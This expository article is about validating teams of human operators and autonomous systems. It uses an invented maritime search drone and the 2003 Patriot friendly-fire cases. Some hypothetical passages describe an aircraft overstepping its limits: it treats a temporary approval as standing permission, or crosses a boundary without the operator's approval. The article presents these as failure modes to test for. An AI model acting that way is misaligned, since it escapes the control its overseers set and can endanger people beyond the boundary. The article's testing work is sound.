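# Validating Teams of Human Operators and Autonomous Systems at Intermediate Levels of Autonomy

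## What validation has to show when a person and a machine share a mission

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to carry out a mission. The people may be in a cockpit, behind a steering wheel or at a remote console, and the machine may be an aircraft, a car or a boat. Validating such a team means gathering evidence that the person and machine together are fit for their real use. Tests of the machine alone cannot supply all of that evidence, because the mission's success also depends on how the person uses the machine and how the machine acts on the person's answers.

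The difficulty is clearest at an intermediate level of autonomy, where the machine makes some decisions, the operator makes others, and some can pass between them during the mission. The operator is anyone who supervises or directs the machine or can take over from it. Engineers call the transfer of a decision or of control, in either direction, a handover.

### Automation and autonomy

The simplest autopilot compares an aircraft's heading with the one the pilot has set and moves the controls to reduce any difference. This is automation, in which a fixed rule links what the device measures to what it does, so a tester who knows the rule can predict the device's behaviour.

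Autonomy starts when a machine builds its own picture of the situation and uses it to choose a course of action. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, explain this with the "OODA loop" of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A person doing a complex task repeatedly observes, orients (forms a mental model of what is going on), decides and acts. An autonomous system runs its own loop, in which orienting and deciding are nontrivial. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) instead stresses delegation, in which someone gives the machine a task that it can carry out without external control. The guidebook does not cover automatic systems without complex rules or the automation of single tasks on a system that a person operates.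 A vehicle that plans its route with elaborate hand-written rules can count as autonomous, because autonomy does not depend on machine learning.

The line between automation and autonomy is still blurred, because nobody has set how complex a system's rules must be for it to count as autonomous. Much of the older research also uses "automation" for both, as do the scales described below.

In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of uncrewed combat aircraft recalls going from pilot to supervisor with one keystroke. Aircrews have traditionally responded to a surprise by assuming a malfunction and fixing it. But an autonomous aircraft can do something both unexpected and correct, so an operator with that habit would sometimes stop it when nothing was wrong. The pilot wants operators to judge surprises on their merits. If they are to do so, validation also has to examine how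 well they judge.

### Who decides: loops, ladders and levels

Three terms usually describe a person's role in overseeing a machine. With a human in the loop, the machine recommends and a person must approve or reject. A human on the loop watches the machine work and steps in only for exceptions. With the human out of the loop, the machine decides and acts with no oversight. The Department of Defense points out that one system may move among all three in a single mission, so testers must examine the transitions as well as the three conditions. They must also test what happens when the machine needs a person and no one responds.

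The guidebook gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle that drives itself along clear roads. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room, and a remote operator steers it through the single open lane. The vehicle drives itself again once it is past the construction. For those few minutes, it depends entirely on an operator who was not watching the road a moment earlier.

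Researchers and regulators have drawn up longer scales. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels. As later work usually cites them, the person does everything at level 1. The computer lists options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then reports. The person learns what happened only by asking at level 8, and only if the computer's logic calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 the computer ignores the person.

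Because a single level of autonomy leaves out too much, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A machine may then gather and sort data without help while a person makes every choice.

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe condition without a driver, within its design limits, and level 5 removes those limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses three levels for artificial intelligence in aviation: assistance to a person, human-machine teaming, and advanced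 automation.

| Scale | What it grades | Where intermediate autonomy lies |
|---|---|---|
| In, on or out of the loop | The person's part in a decision | On the loop, and any mission that mixes the three |
| Sheridan and Verplank | How much the computer may do before, or without, the person's consent | Levels 5 to 7 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The same, for each of four stages | Middle settings for selecting or carrying out an action, or settings that differ sharply between stages |
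| SAE International | How much of the driving the car does | Levels 2 and 3, and level 4 where a remote person helps |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency | The role of an artificial-intelligence system beside its user | Level 2, and the part of level 3 that a person still supervises |

The last column applies the definition of intermediate autonomy given above, which is not part of the scales. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer only advises below level 5, and above level 7 the operator can no longer count on being told what it did. Such scales provide useful vocabulary, though researchers have criticized them as design tools. The popular claim that the middle levels are the hardest to validate needs separate evidence.

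A level of autonomy means little unless it is tied to a specific function. Anduril's YFQ-44A is an uncrewed jet built to fly alongside crewed fighters. When the US Air Force had one fire a missile at a digital target in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. The aircraft may therefore have a high level of autonomy for flying and a low one for firing weapons, and a single level for the whole jet would describe neither. US weapons policy also classifies autonomy by function. Under the directive that the Department of Defense summarises in its guidebook, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The classification does not depend on how the system travels to the target.

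### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that it is fit for its real use, including uses that the specification's writers did not foresee. The Department of Defense defines the two terms similarly and adds that validation should take place in the most realistic environment achievable.

Meeting a specification does not establish that a system can do what its operators need. Designers intended the laser-guided GBU-12 bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out techniques for doing so with the same weapon. Even a perfect record against the original specification would not have shown how likely those crews were to hit a moving truck. The crews closed this gap by adapting. The guidebook warns that with autonomous systems, testers will probably have to do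 this work, because no operator is continuously at the controls.

For a team, the specification is likely to cover even less. Engineers can specify how quickly a request must appear on a screen, and a technician can verify it with a timer. But the operator must also understand the request, have the facts needed to answer it and answer well. That depends on the conditions of use, including who the operator is and what else is happening at the time.

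### An invented search mission

The following example and its numbers are invented. One operator supervises an uncrewed aircraft that searches the sea in 30-minute missions. The aircraft may change its own route within its assigned area, but it needs the operator's approval to leave the area, perhaps to follow a drifting raft or get around a squall. It sends two such requests per mission, and the operator has 20 seconds to answer each one. The requirement allows at most one missed or wrong answer per 1,000 requests. An answer is missed if the operator does not give it within the 20 seconds, and wrong if the operator approves a departure that should have been refused or refuses one that should have been approved.

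The arrangement is intermediate because the operator is on the loop for routes inside the area and in the loop for departures from it. The requirement allows the team only one failure in 1,000 requests. At two requests per mission, that is one failure in 500 missions, or 250 hours of flying.

The one-in-1,000 rule is also incomplete because it counts only answers to requests. It misses an aircraft that leaves its area without asking, and an operator who fails to stop a poor route inside the area. A team could verify that it complies with the rule and still be unfit to search the sea.

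### How two sound parts fail together

Tate and Sparrow use early autopilots as an illustration, without giving accident figures. Designing a device to hold a given bearing and altitude was fairly straightforward, but designing procedures that let pilots and autopilots cooperate smoothly, without an occasional crash, was much harder. An engineer can use instruments to test whether an autopilot holds its course, with no pilot present. But cooperation depends on whether the pilot knows what the autopilot is holding and when it will disengage, which engineers can't determine by measuring the autopilot alone.

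Their general term is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts. One of their examples, which involves no autonomy, is a satellite telephone call in which two people tend to start talking at the same moment and then stop at the same moment. The fault appears only when normal habits of conversation are combined with the link's delay.

The same thing can happen in the search mission, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose the aircraft passes its tests because it sends every request correctly and obeys every answer. Suppose also that the operator gives a bad answer (missed or wrong) to one request in 10,000 when free, and to one in 50 when busy with something else, such as a radio call. If *b* is the share of requests that arrive while the operator is busy, the overall rate of bad answers is

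(1 − *b*) × 0.0001 + *b* × 0.02.

Testers study the operator separately, sending practice requests at random moments, and find that he or she is busy 4 per cent of the time, so *b* is 0.04. The rate is then about 0.9 bad answers per 1,000 requests, just inside the requirement, and both parts have passed.

At sea, the same squall that triggers the aircraft's request to leave its area also sets off radio calls from ships, so requests are more likely to arrive when the operator is busy. Suppose one request in five now arrives at such a time. With *b* at 0.2, the rate rises to about 4.1 per 1,000, four times the limit. The software and the operator's skill are unchanged. The rate rises because the requests coincide more often with the operator's other work, and neither set of separate tests included that timing.

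Separate tests are still useful. The Department of Defense recommends testing each artificial-intelligence component independently, then within the complete system, using the early results to guide the later tests. It also notes that some interactions can be tested only in the integrated system. In the squall case, testers who knew the error rates of a free and a busy operator would know which combination to try next.

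It would be better still to predict how a system will perform from its design, as other branches of engineering normally do. A bridge designer knows what load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, so testing need only confirm that the builders followed the design. Tate and Sparrow found no comparable science for autonomous systems in 2018. They expected even very simple missions to need considerable experiment and adjustment when a system had to team closely with people.

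### Where practice stands in 2026

Some of those experiments now take place in the air. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level orders to a single uncrewed jet, a YFQ-44A, in flight. ExecutiveGov described the orders as broad tactical instructions. Software on board the uncrewed jet, rather than the pilot, interpreted them and turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time.

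FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes an earlier flight, in October 2025, in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a stand-in for the newer jets. In the 2026 flight, the F-22 directed an aircraft that the Air Force is buying. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft of this class by 2032.

The flight shows that the chain from a pilot's order to a jet's manoeuvre can work. Neither Stassis nor ExecutiveGov reports how many orders the pilot gave, whether the software misread any, or how well the pilot could foresee what the jet would do next. Validating the team would require this information, though a demonstration does not. The Air Force plans to use the flight data in further software integration and developmental testing, which is a modest and reasonable use.

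A more realistic test came in December 2026. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that YFQ-44As and their General Atomics counterparts, YFQ-42s, left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise alongside crewed fighters. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit that prepares these aircraft for service, had said he hoped to learn technical things there, such as whether the radio and the target-marking button work. He expected lessons about trust in the aircraft to be just as valuable. A specification can cover the button, but testers would first have to decide how to measure trust. Because a pilot who always trusts the aircraft is no safer than one who never does, they would want to know whether pilots trust it when trust is warranted.

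The US Department of Defense says one of the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems is that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It says current metrics rely on single-use test cases that take no account of people and machines working as partners. Test instruments often give an incomplete view of the machine's status and priorities, so testers struggle to compare designs that divide the work differently. This assessment dates from September 2025 and concerns military systems, and methods may have improved since then. It is still credible because the department also buys these systems and has little reason to understate its own ability to test them.

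According to the guidebook, traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may not capture how a person performs in a complex and changing setting. This warning applies to the search mission, where the invented requirement measures only reaction time, through its 20-second limit, and accuracy, through its count of wrong answers.

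## How operator and machine come to understand the mission differently

The invented rule for the search mission counts wrong answers without distinguishing their causes. Some come from haste. Others are reasonable given what the operator sees on the screen and hears on the radio, but the aircraft's software is working from different data. More practice may help a hasty operator but does little for one whose screen is out of date.

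Shared mission understanding means that operator and machine agree closely enough for the task on the goal and its limits, the current situation, the plan, and who has authority over each decision. The machine's "understanding" here is only what its software stores and acts on, such as an objective, a map, a route and a list of permissions. A tester can compare this stored data with the operator's beliefs without settling whether a machine can understand in any fuller sense, which researchers dispute.

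### Common ground and shared mental models

Psychologists who study conversation use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) applied the idea to machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*. Suppose the operator of the search aircraft hears of a squall that the aircraft's radar has also detected. If the operator does not know about the detection, he or she may waste time sending a warning. An operator who assumes that the radar has detected the squall when it has not will fail to send a warning that the aircraft needs.

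Klein and colleagues held that joint work rests on a "basic compact", a usually unspoken commitment to pursue the shared goal and to warn partners when one can no longer do one's part. Partners must also be able to predict and redirect each other. As events change, what the partners know goes out of date, so they have to keep repairing their common ground by signalling and checking. Several of the ten challenges concern this repair, such as making a machine's status and intentions obvious to its teammates. Another is to limit the effort of coordination, since an operator who receives a report on everything will soon stop reading. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) applied a method for monitoring common ground to the dialogue between two fighter pilots, with the aim of developing software that could coach a team.

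A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, used to predict what it will do. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on teams (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), such models may cover the equipment, the task, the teammates, and how the team divides and coordinates its work. Studies have found that human teams perform better when their members' models agree. Much of this knowledge comes from training and changes slowly, whereas common ground changes by the minute. An operator may know how the search aircraft plans its routes but not which route it is flying now.

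The operator and the machine can agree without holding the same information. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) cites an older definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, in which each team member needs the facts that their own responsibilities require. The search operator can ignore the engine temperature until it threatens the mission. But the two must agree wherever one's decision depends on the other's data, so a tester has a short list of things to compare.

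### The goal and its limits

A goal loses detail each time someone passes it on. Suppose a coastguard officer bars the search aircraft from crossing the eastern edge of its area because rescue helicopters are flying low beyond it. The officer gives the operator the boundary without the reason. The operator enters four corner points, and the software stores a line on a map. Later a squall blocks the aircraft's path, and the software requests a detour of a few hundred metres to the east. The request shows only the squall and the distance. The detour seems minor to the operator, who approves it to avoid the bad weather and sends the aircraft towards the helicopters.

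Every person and device in this chain followed its instructions. But the reason for the limit was lost at the first step, and without it nobody could tell a boundary drawn for convenience from one that keeps aircraft apart. A human pilot might have asked why the line was there. Broader orders make the problem worse because the software must infer more of the intention behind them. The tactical instructions that the F-22 pilot gave the uncrewed jet in October 2026 are an example of such orders.

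Including the reason in an order helps only if the operator or the machine can use it. A tester can check this by giving the team the same order twice, with reasons that call for different responses to a squall. If the team responds the same way both times, the reason had no effect.

### The present situation

Operator and machine usually use different sensors. The search operator may have ships' radio reports and broadcast positions, while the aircraft has a camera and a radar. A person or the software must then match radar echoes to reported ships, which engineers call correlation. If the software matches an echo to the wrong ship, each side still has a complete and consistent picture, and the two can exchange messages about "contact 4" for some time while meaning different ships.

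Operator and machine can also differ on whether the equipment is working. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes repeated losses of the data link the strike group used to share positions, and stale or missing displays of the signals that identify friendly aircraft. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. An empty display may mean that no friendly aircraft is there or that the function has failed, and these call for opposite decisions.

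A communication delay can leave the operator and the software with different information about the mission even when every sensor works. Suppose messages between the search aircraft and its operator take six seconds each way. The camera detects a possible raft drifting over the boundary, and the software sends a request to follow it and starts a 20-second timer. The request appears on the operator's screen six seconds later, with a fresh 20-second countdown. The operator approves after 11 seconds, and the approval reaches the aircraft six seconds later, 23 seconds after the software started its timer. The software has already recorded a missed answer and resumed the search pattern, but the operator's screen shows "approved".

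At minute 14 the object is still in view, so the software sends another request. The operator, who thinks the aircraft is already following the raft, takes the message for a duplicate and dismisses it, which the software records as a refusal. At minute 16 the coastguard asks for an update, and the operator reports that the aircraft is tracking the raft. At minute 20 the operator notices that the aircraft is still well inside its area, but the raft has drifted out of the camera's range.

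Both of the mission's requests failed, although the operator answered the original one with nine seconds left on the only clock on the screen. The requirement allows 20 seconds but does not define whose clock counts. A laboratory trial with the console wired directly to a simulator would not reveal the gap, because the two timers would agree.

### The plan

An autonomous aircraft may revise its route many times in a mission. If it can change its route without approval, its designers may see no reason to have it report the change. But a permitted change can still mislead the operator. Suppose an aircraft is searching an area with ten lanes, numbered from south to north. Each lane takes three minutes to search, and the operator's screen shows how many lanes are complete but not which ones.

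| Minute | What the aircraft does | What the operator concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts on lane 1 | It will search lanes 1 to 10 in order |
| 9 | Detects a squall over lanes 4 to 6, moves them to the end of the plan and goes on to lane 7 | Nothing has changed, since the screen shows three lanes complete |
| 18 | Has searched lanes 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 | Six complete lanes must be lanes 1 to 6, so a ship that offers help should take lanes 8 to 10 |
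| 21 | Finishes lane 10 and requests permission to leave the area after a drifting object | Lane 7 is done and the ship has the rest, so the aircraft is free to go |
| 30 | Ends the mission outside the area | The whole area has been searched |

Nobody has searched lanes 4 to 6, even though the aircraft stayed within its authority, the counter was accurate, and the operator answered promptly. An assessor who watched only the operator's screen would score the approval as correct, and would need the flight log to see that three lanes were still unsearched. To understand the error, the assessor would also need to know what the operator believed at minute 21, which researchers can find out in trials by pausing the simulation and asking.

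It would make more sense to report a change only when it affects something the operator has told others or will soon have to decide, since reporting every revision would fill the screen with updates. The move from lane 4 to lane 7 is worth reporting because the operator may have to tell other searchers which lanes remain.

### Who holds authority

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about what state the machine is in or what it will do next. It arises only when a control or order has different effects in different states. Another person or the machine itself changes the state, and the operator misses or forgets the change and gives an order that would have been right before it. Nothing seems wrong to the operator until the machine responds. Analysts can search a design for these situations automatically if they also model the operator's beliefs, but they have to know that the operator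 will rely on that order.

An approval can also cause confusion about authority. Suppose the search operator lets the aircraft leave its area to follow a raft, and the software stores this as permission to be outside until further notice. When the camera loses the raft, the aircraft keeps searching outside the boundary. The operator meant the permission to last only while the aircraft was following the raft, so the aircraft is exceeding its authority, although its software records no violation. The operator may not notice for some time, since people seldom watch for something they think a machine cannot do.

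The machine may also cross a limit that is clear. Suppose the route software weighs the boundary against other factors, such as route length. It nearly always stays inside, but it crosses without the operator's approval when a squall makes every route within the area very long. This is a particular problem for a team because the operator plans his or her own work around a limit that usually holds. Testers therefore need to record how often the machine crosses the limit and how soon the operator finds out.

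### Trust that does not match competence

Operators could discover most of these disagreements by checking, and how often they check depends on how much they trust the machine. As with the fighter pilots at Emerald Flag, the aim is for operators to trust the machine where that trust is warranted, since needless checks also take time from their other work.

Explanations change how people respond to a machine, though not always for the better. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Chien and colleagues (2020) in which software proposed new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When participants could see the reasons for a proposal, they complied twice as often, and their trust in the software no longer predicted whether they would comply. More compliance improves the mission only if the proposals are good, so a useful trial would include some poor routes with plausible explanations.

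### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is an air and missile defence system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

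The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on the night of 22 March. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait. As its pilot began to descend, the battery's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and their missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

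Several gaps in shared understanding contributed to what happened in that minute. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most probably a power failure, but the cockpit did not display it, so the airmen had no reason to use the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad. They were based on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The battery could have checked an unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.

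The board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft near the batteries and the crew's training. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The two sets of findings are compatible, but the British board's are more useful to a tester because they identify several points at which a trial could have exposed the danger before the war.

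Commanders then added a safeguard. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion's command centre, wanting to prepare to fire, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once and destroyed an F/A-18. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. The safeguard had created the conditions for this mode confusion, because bringing a launcher to ready now also allowed the system to fire it automatically.

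Published accounts differ on whether the command centre ordered the launch. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's summary described two batteries and the centre all mistaking the fighter for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary as saying the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. Hawley also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and thinks the interceptor found the fighter while searching for a missile that did not exist. The case for mode confusion rests mainly on his account. In either version, the agreement among the batteries and the centre was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody had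 an independent way to tell that the track was false.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, set the two losses against some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the board judged the missile defence a substantial success. However, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. A crew that saw friendly aircraft pass safely day after day had good reason to trust the system in general, but when the system signalled an attack, the relevant figure was two wrong engagements in 11.

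That trust also had a history. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the fault and operator training did not cover it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume that air-defence systems routinely shared and correlated their data, although the systems had neither the links nor the means to do so. It recommended giving operators more control.

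Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral source, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also describe crews being trained to trust the system. By 2017, he wrote, the Army had added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not substantially lengthened training. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

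### Who passes information unasked

According to Hawley, a timely reminder that the batteries were in automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18. Researchers who study teams call sending such unprompted messages "pushing" information, as opposed to "pulling" it by asking. Pushing requires a partner to anticipate what someone else needs, so it is a rough sign of how well the partner keeps track of the team.

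*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on a project that ran from 2011 to 2016 and used a software crew member to measure differences in how operator and machine understood the mission. Crews of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled height and speed, and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the route details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a suitable height and speed, and the photographer had to report when the picture was good. The researchers could therefore look for a known sequence of messages in the chat.

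*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew that differed in who or what served as pilot. In the first, the pilot was a synthetic teammate, a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and reasoning. In the second, the pilot was an ordinary human participant, and in the third, an experimenter who acted as an expert and coordinated well. Ten crews of each kind flew five 40-minute missions.

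*The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (2016) reports that crews with the synthetic pilot did as well on the mission as a whole as crews with ordinary human pilots, but processed individual targets less efficiently. Members of the crews with the synthetic pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it, and this changed little from mission to mission. In an analysis published in 2017, Demir and colleagues found that such crews both requested and volunteered information less than all-human crews did. An evaluator who recorded only mission scores would have judged the synthetic pilot equal to a novice human and missed the weakness in coordination.

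The software may not have caused all of it. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, describe an experiment in which the third crew member was always human, but some participants were told the third member was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, those participants tended to ignore the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely. People may therefore withhold information from a machine because of what they expect of it, which leaves the machine with less to pass on. Testers can separate the two causes by including crews who think their human pilot is a program.

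The synthetic pilot is also dated, since a modern language model would handle chat far more fluently than a cognitive model of the early 2010s. A fluent model might still fail to volunteer the right fact at the right moment, and distinguishing between pushing and pulling information is still a good way to test for that.

### Whether a machine can share an understanding

Humr and colleagues argue that intelligent autonomous systems cannot develop shared situation awareness with people, for three reasons. The systems lack requisite variety, meaning a range of responses as wide as the range of situations they may face. They cannot reason counterfactually about what would have happened otherwise. They also lack "algedonic" feedback, a signal like pain or pleasure that makes urgent matters override routine work. On this view, a machine and its operator may exchange correct data without sharing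 an understanding of what the data mean.

Other researchers judge machines by function. McNeese and colleagues, quoted by Lyons and colleagues, count a technology as autonomous if it can do the essential task work and teamwork of a human teammate. Lyons and colleagues add that a machine can take on the role of a teammate when the work makes it and its user highly dependent on each other. Mustafa Demir co-wrote both the synthetic teammate studies and the paper that denies machines shared awareness, so the positions are less opposed than they may seem. A machine might perform a teammate's functions well enough for a given task and still lack what people mean by understanding.

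The paper by Humr and colleagues makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment that could settle the question. Its "cannot" also seems too strong, because no human operator has a response ready for every situation either, and a route planner that simulates several routes before choosing one already does a limited kind of "what if" reasoning. The paper's reasons are more convincing as a list of weaknesses to test for. For example, testers could check whether the machine changes its priorities in response to a mounting emergency that its designers did not foresee.

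The dispute matters most to testers when they generalize beyond the cases they tested. Suppose the operator's beliefs match the search aircraft's data in 200 rehearsed situations. If both partners were people, the tester could reasonably expect them to notice a disagreement in a new situation, because people question what surprises them. A machine may have matched the operator 200 times without being able to detect a mismatch. The tester should measure that ability directly by planting a disagreement, such as a wrong boundary in the aircraft's map, and timing how long the team takes to find and correct it. This trial is useful whichever side of the dispute is right.

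## Writing down who may decide what, and finding unsafe handovers

A tester who wants to plant a wrong boundary in the search aircraft's map first needs a record of the correct boundary and of who may let the aircraft cross it. Projects usually begin with a less precise document, a concept of operations, which describes in ordinary language how people will use a system. For the search mission, it might read, "The aircraft searches its assigned area, and the operator approves any departure." Testers could not use that sentence to pass or fail a team, because it leaves out how long an approval lasts and what the aircraft does while it waits for one. The Department of Defense reports that concepts of operations for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and recommends clear, testable requirements for authority, responsibility and handovers.

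### From a description to a test

Designers and testers can get from such a description to a test in five steps:

1. List every decision in the mission, and split any decision that changes owner partway through.
2. For each decision, write down who makes it, who may overrule it, what event passes it to someone else, how long that person has, and what happens if nobody answers.
3. Work out what each party must be able to see, foresee and command in order to do its part.
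4. Look for situations in which an order, or the lack of one, would lead to harm.
5. Turn each of these situations into a requirement that someone can measure, and write the test at the same time.

When nobody can devise a test for a requirement, it is usually because some decision still has no clear owner or no time limit.

### An authority table for the search mission

The table below covers six functions of the search mission. Its entries are invented, like the rest of the example.

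| Function | Who decides | Who may veto | What triggers a handover | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route inside the area | Aircraft | Operator, at any time | Squalls cut off some lanes, so someone must choose which to drop | 60 seconds | The aircraft searches the lanes it can reach and reports the rest as unsearched |
| Speed and height | Aircraft, above 150 metres | Operator, at any time | The aircraft needs to go lower to see under cloud | 20 seconds | It stays above 150 metres |
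| Sensor pointing | Aircraft | Operator, by taking the camera | The operator takes the camera or stops steering it | 30 seconds without steering | The camera returns to the search pattern |
| Identifying contacts | Operator, after a suggestion from the software | Nobody | The software detects an object that matches no reported ship | 60 seconds | The contact stays "unknown" and the software logs its position |
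| Leaving the area | Operator | Coastguard officer | A possible raft drifts over the boundary, or a squall blocks every route inside | 20 seconds | The aircraft stays inside |
| Returning home | Operator, until fuel falls to the reserve; then the aircraft | Nobody, once fuel is at the reserve | Fuel falls to the reserve, or the link fails for 60 seconds | 20 seconds' warning | The aircraft flies home by a stored route |

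Filling in the rows already exposes faults that were not visible in the one-sentence description. The aircraft has to leave the search area to reach its base on the coast. If the link fails, the aircraft must stay inside the area until someone approves a departure, according to one row, but must fly home according to another. The designers have to rank the two rules, perhaps by giving the aircraft standing permission to fly home across the western edge, away from the helicopters.

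The time limits also conflict. When a possible raft appears close to the boundary, the operator has 60 seconds to identify it but only 20 to decide whether the aircraft may follow it. An operator who takes 40 seconds to identify the object, as the table allows, has already missed the deadline for answering the request to follow.

Testers should pay particular attention to the last column, because operators are most likely to be silent when they are overloaded or the link is down. Staying inside the area is a good default when helicopters are flying beyond the boundary, but a bad one when a squall is spreading across the whole area.

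### Why one level is not enough

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, leaving the area is at level 5, because the aircraft leaves only if the operator approves. Choosing the route inside the area is at about level 7, because the aircraft acts and then reports. Averaging these to call the whole aircraft "level 6" would be wrong, because a level 6 aircraft acts unless the operator objects in time, and no decision in the table is made that way. The decision to return home also changes level during the mission, when the fuel falls to the reserve.

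The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticizes levels of autonomy more broadly. Its task force reviewed many studies of these levels that the department had funded, and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It thought them counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer rather than its collaboration with the operator. It also thought they wrongly implied that machines have discrete levels of intelligence and that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. The board wanted designers to allocate each cognitive function explicitly to the person or the computer, and to let the allocation vary with the phase of the mission and the echelon (the position in the chain of command). The authority table does this on a small scale, and includes an echelon above the operator because the coastguard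 officer may veto a departure.

Some researchers still defend levels of autonomy. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents them as a shared language for designers, engineers, commanders and policymakers. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, took an eight-level scale from NASA and gave each level a name, a diagram and a label for whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. They then used the scale to produce two designs for supervising uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. In the level 4 design, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the level 6 design, the software generated tasks and started on the best one, and the operator could intervene only afterwards.

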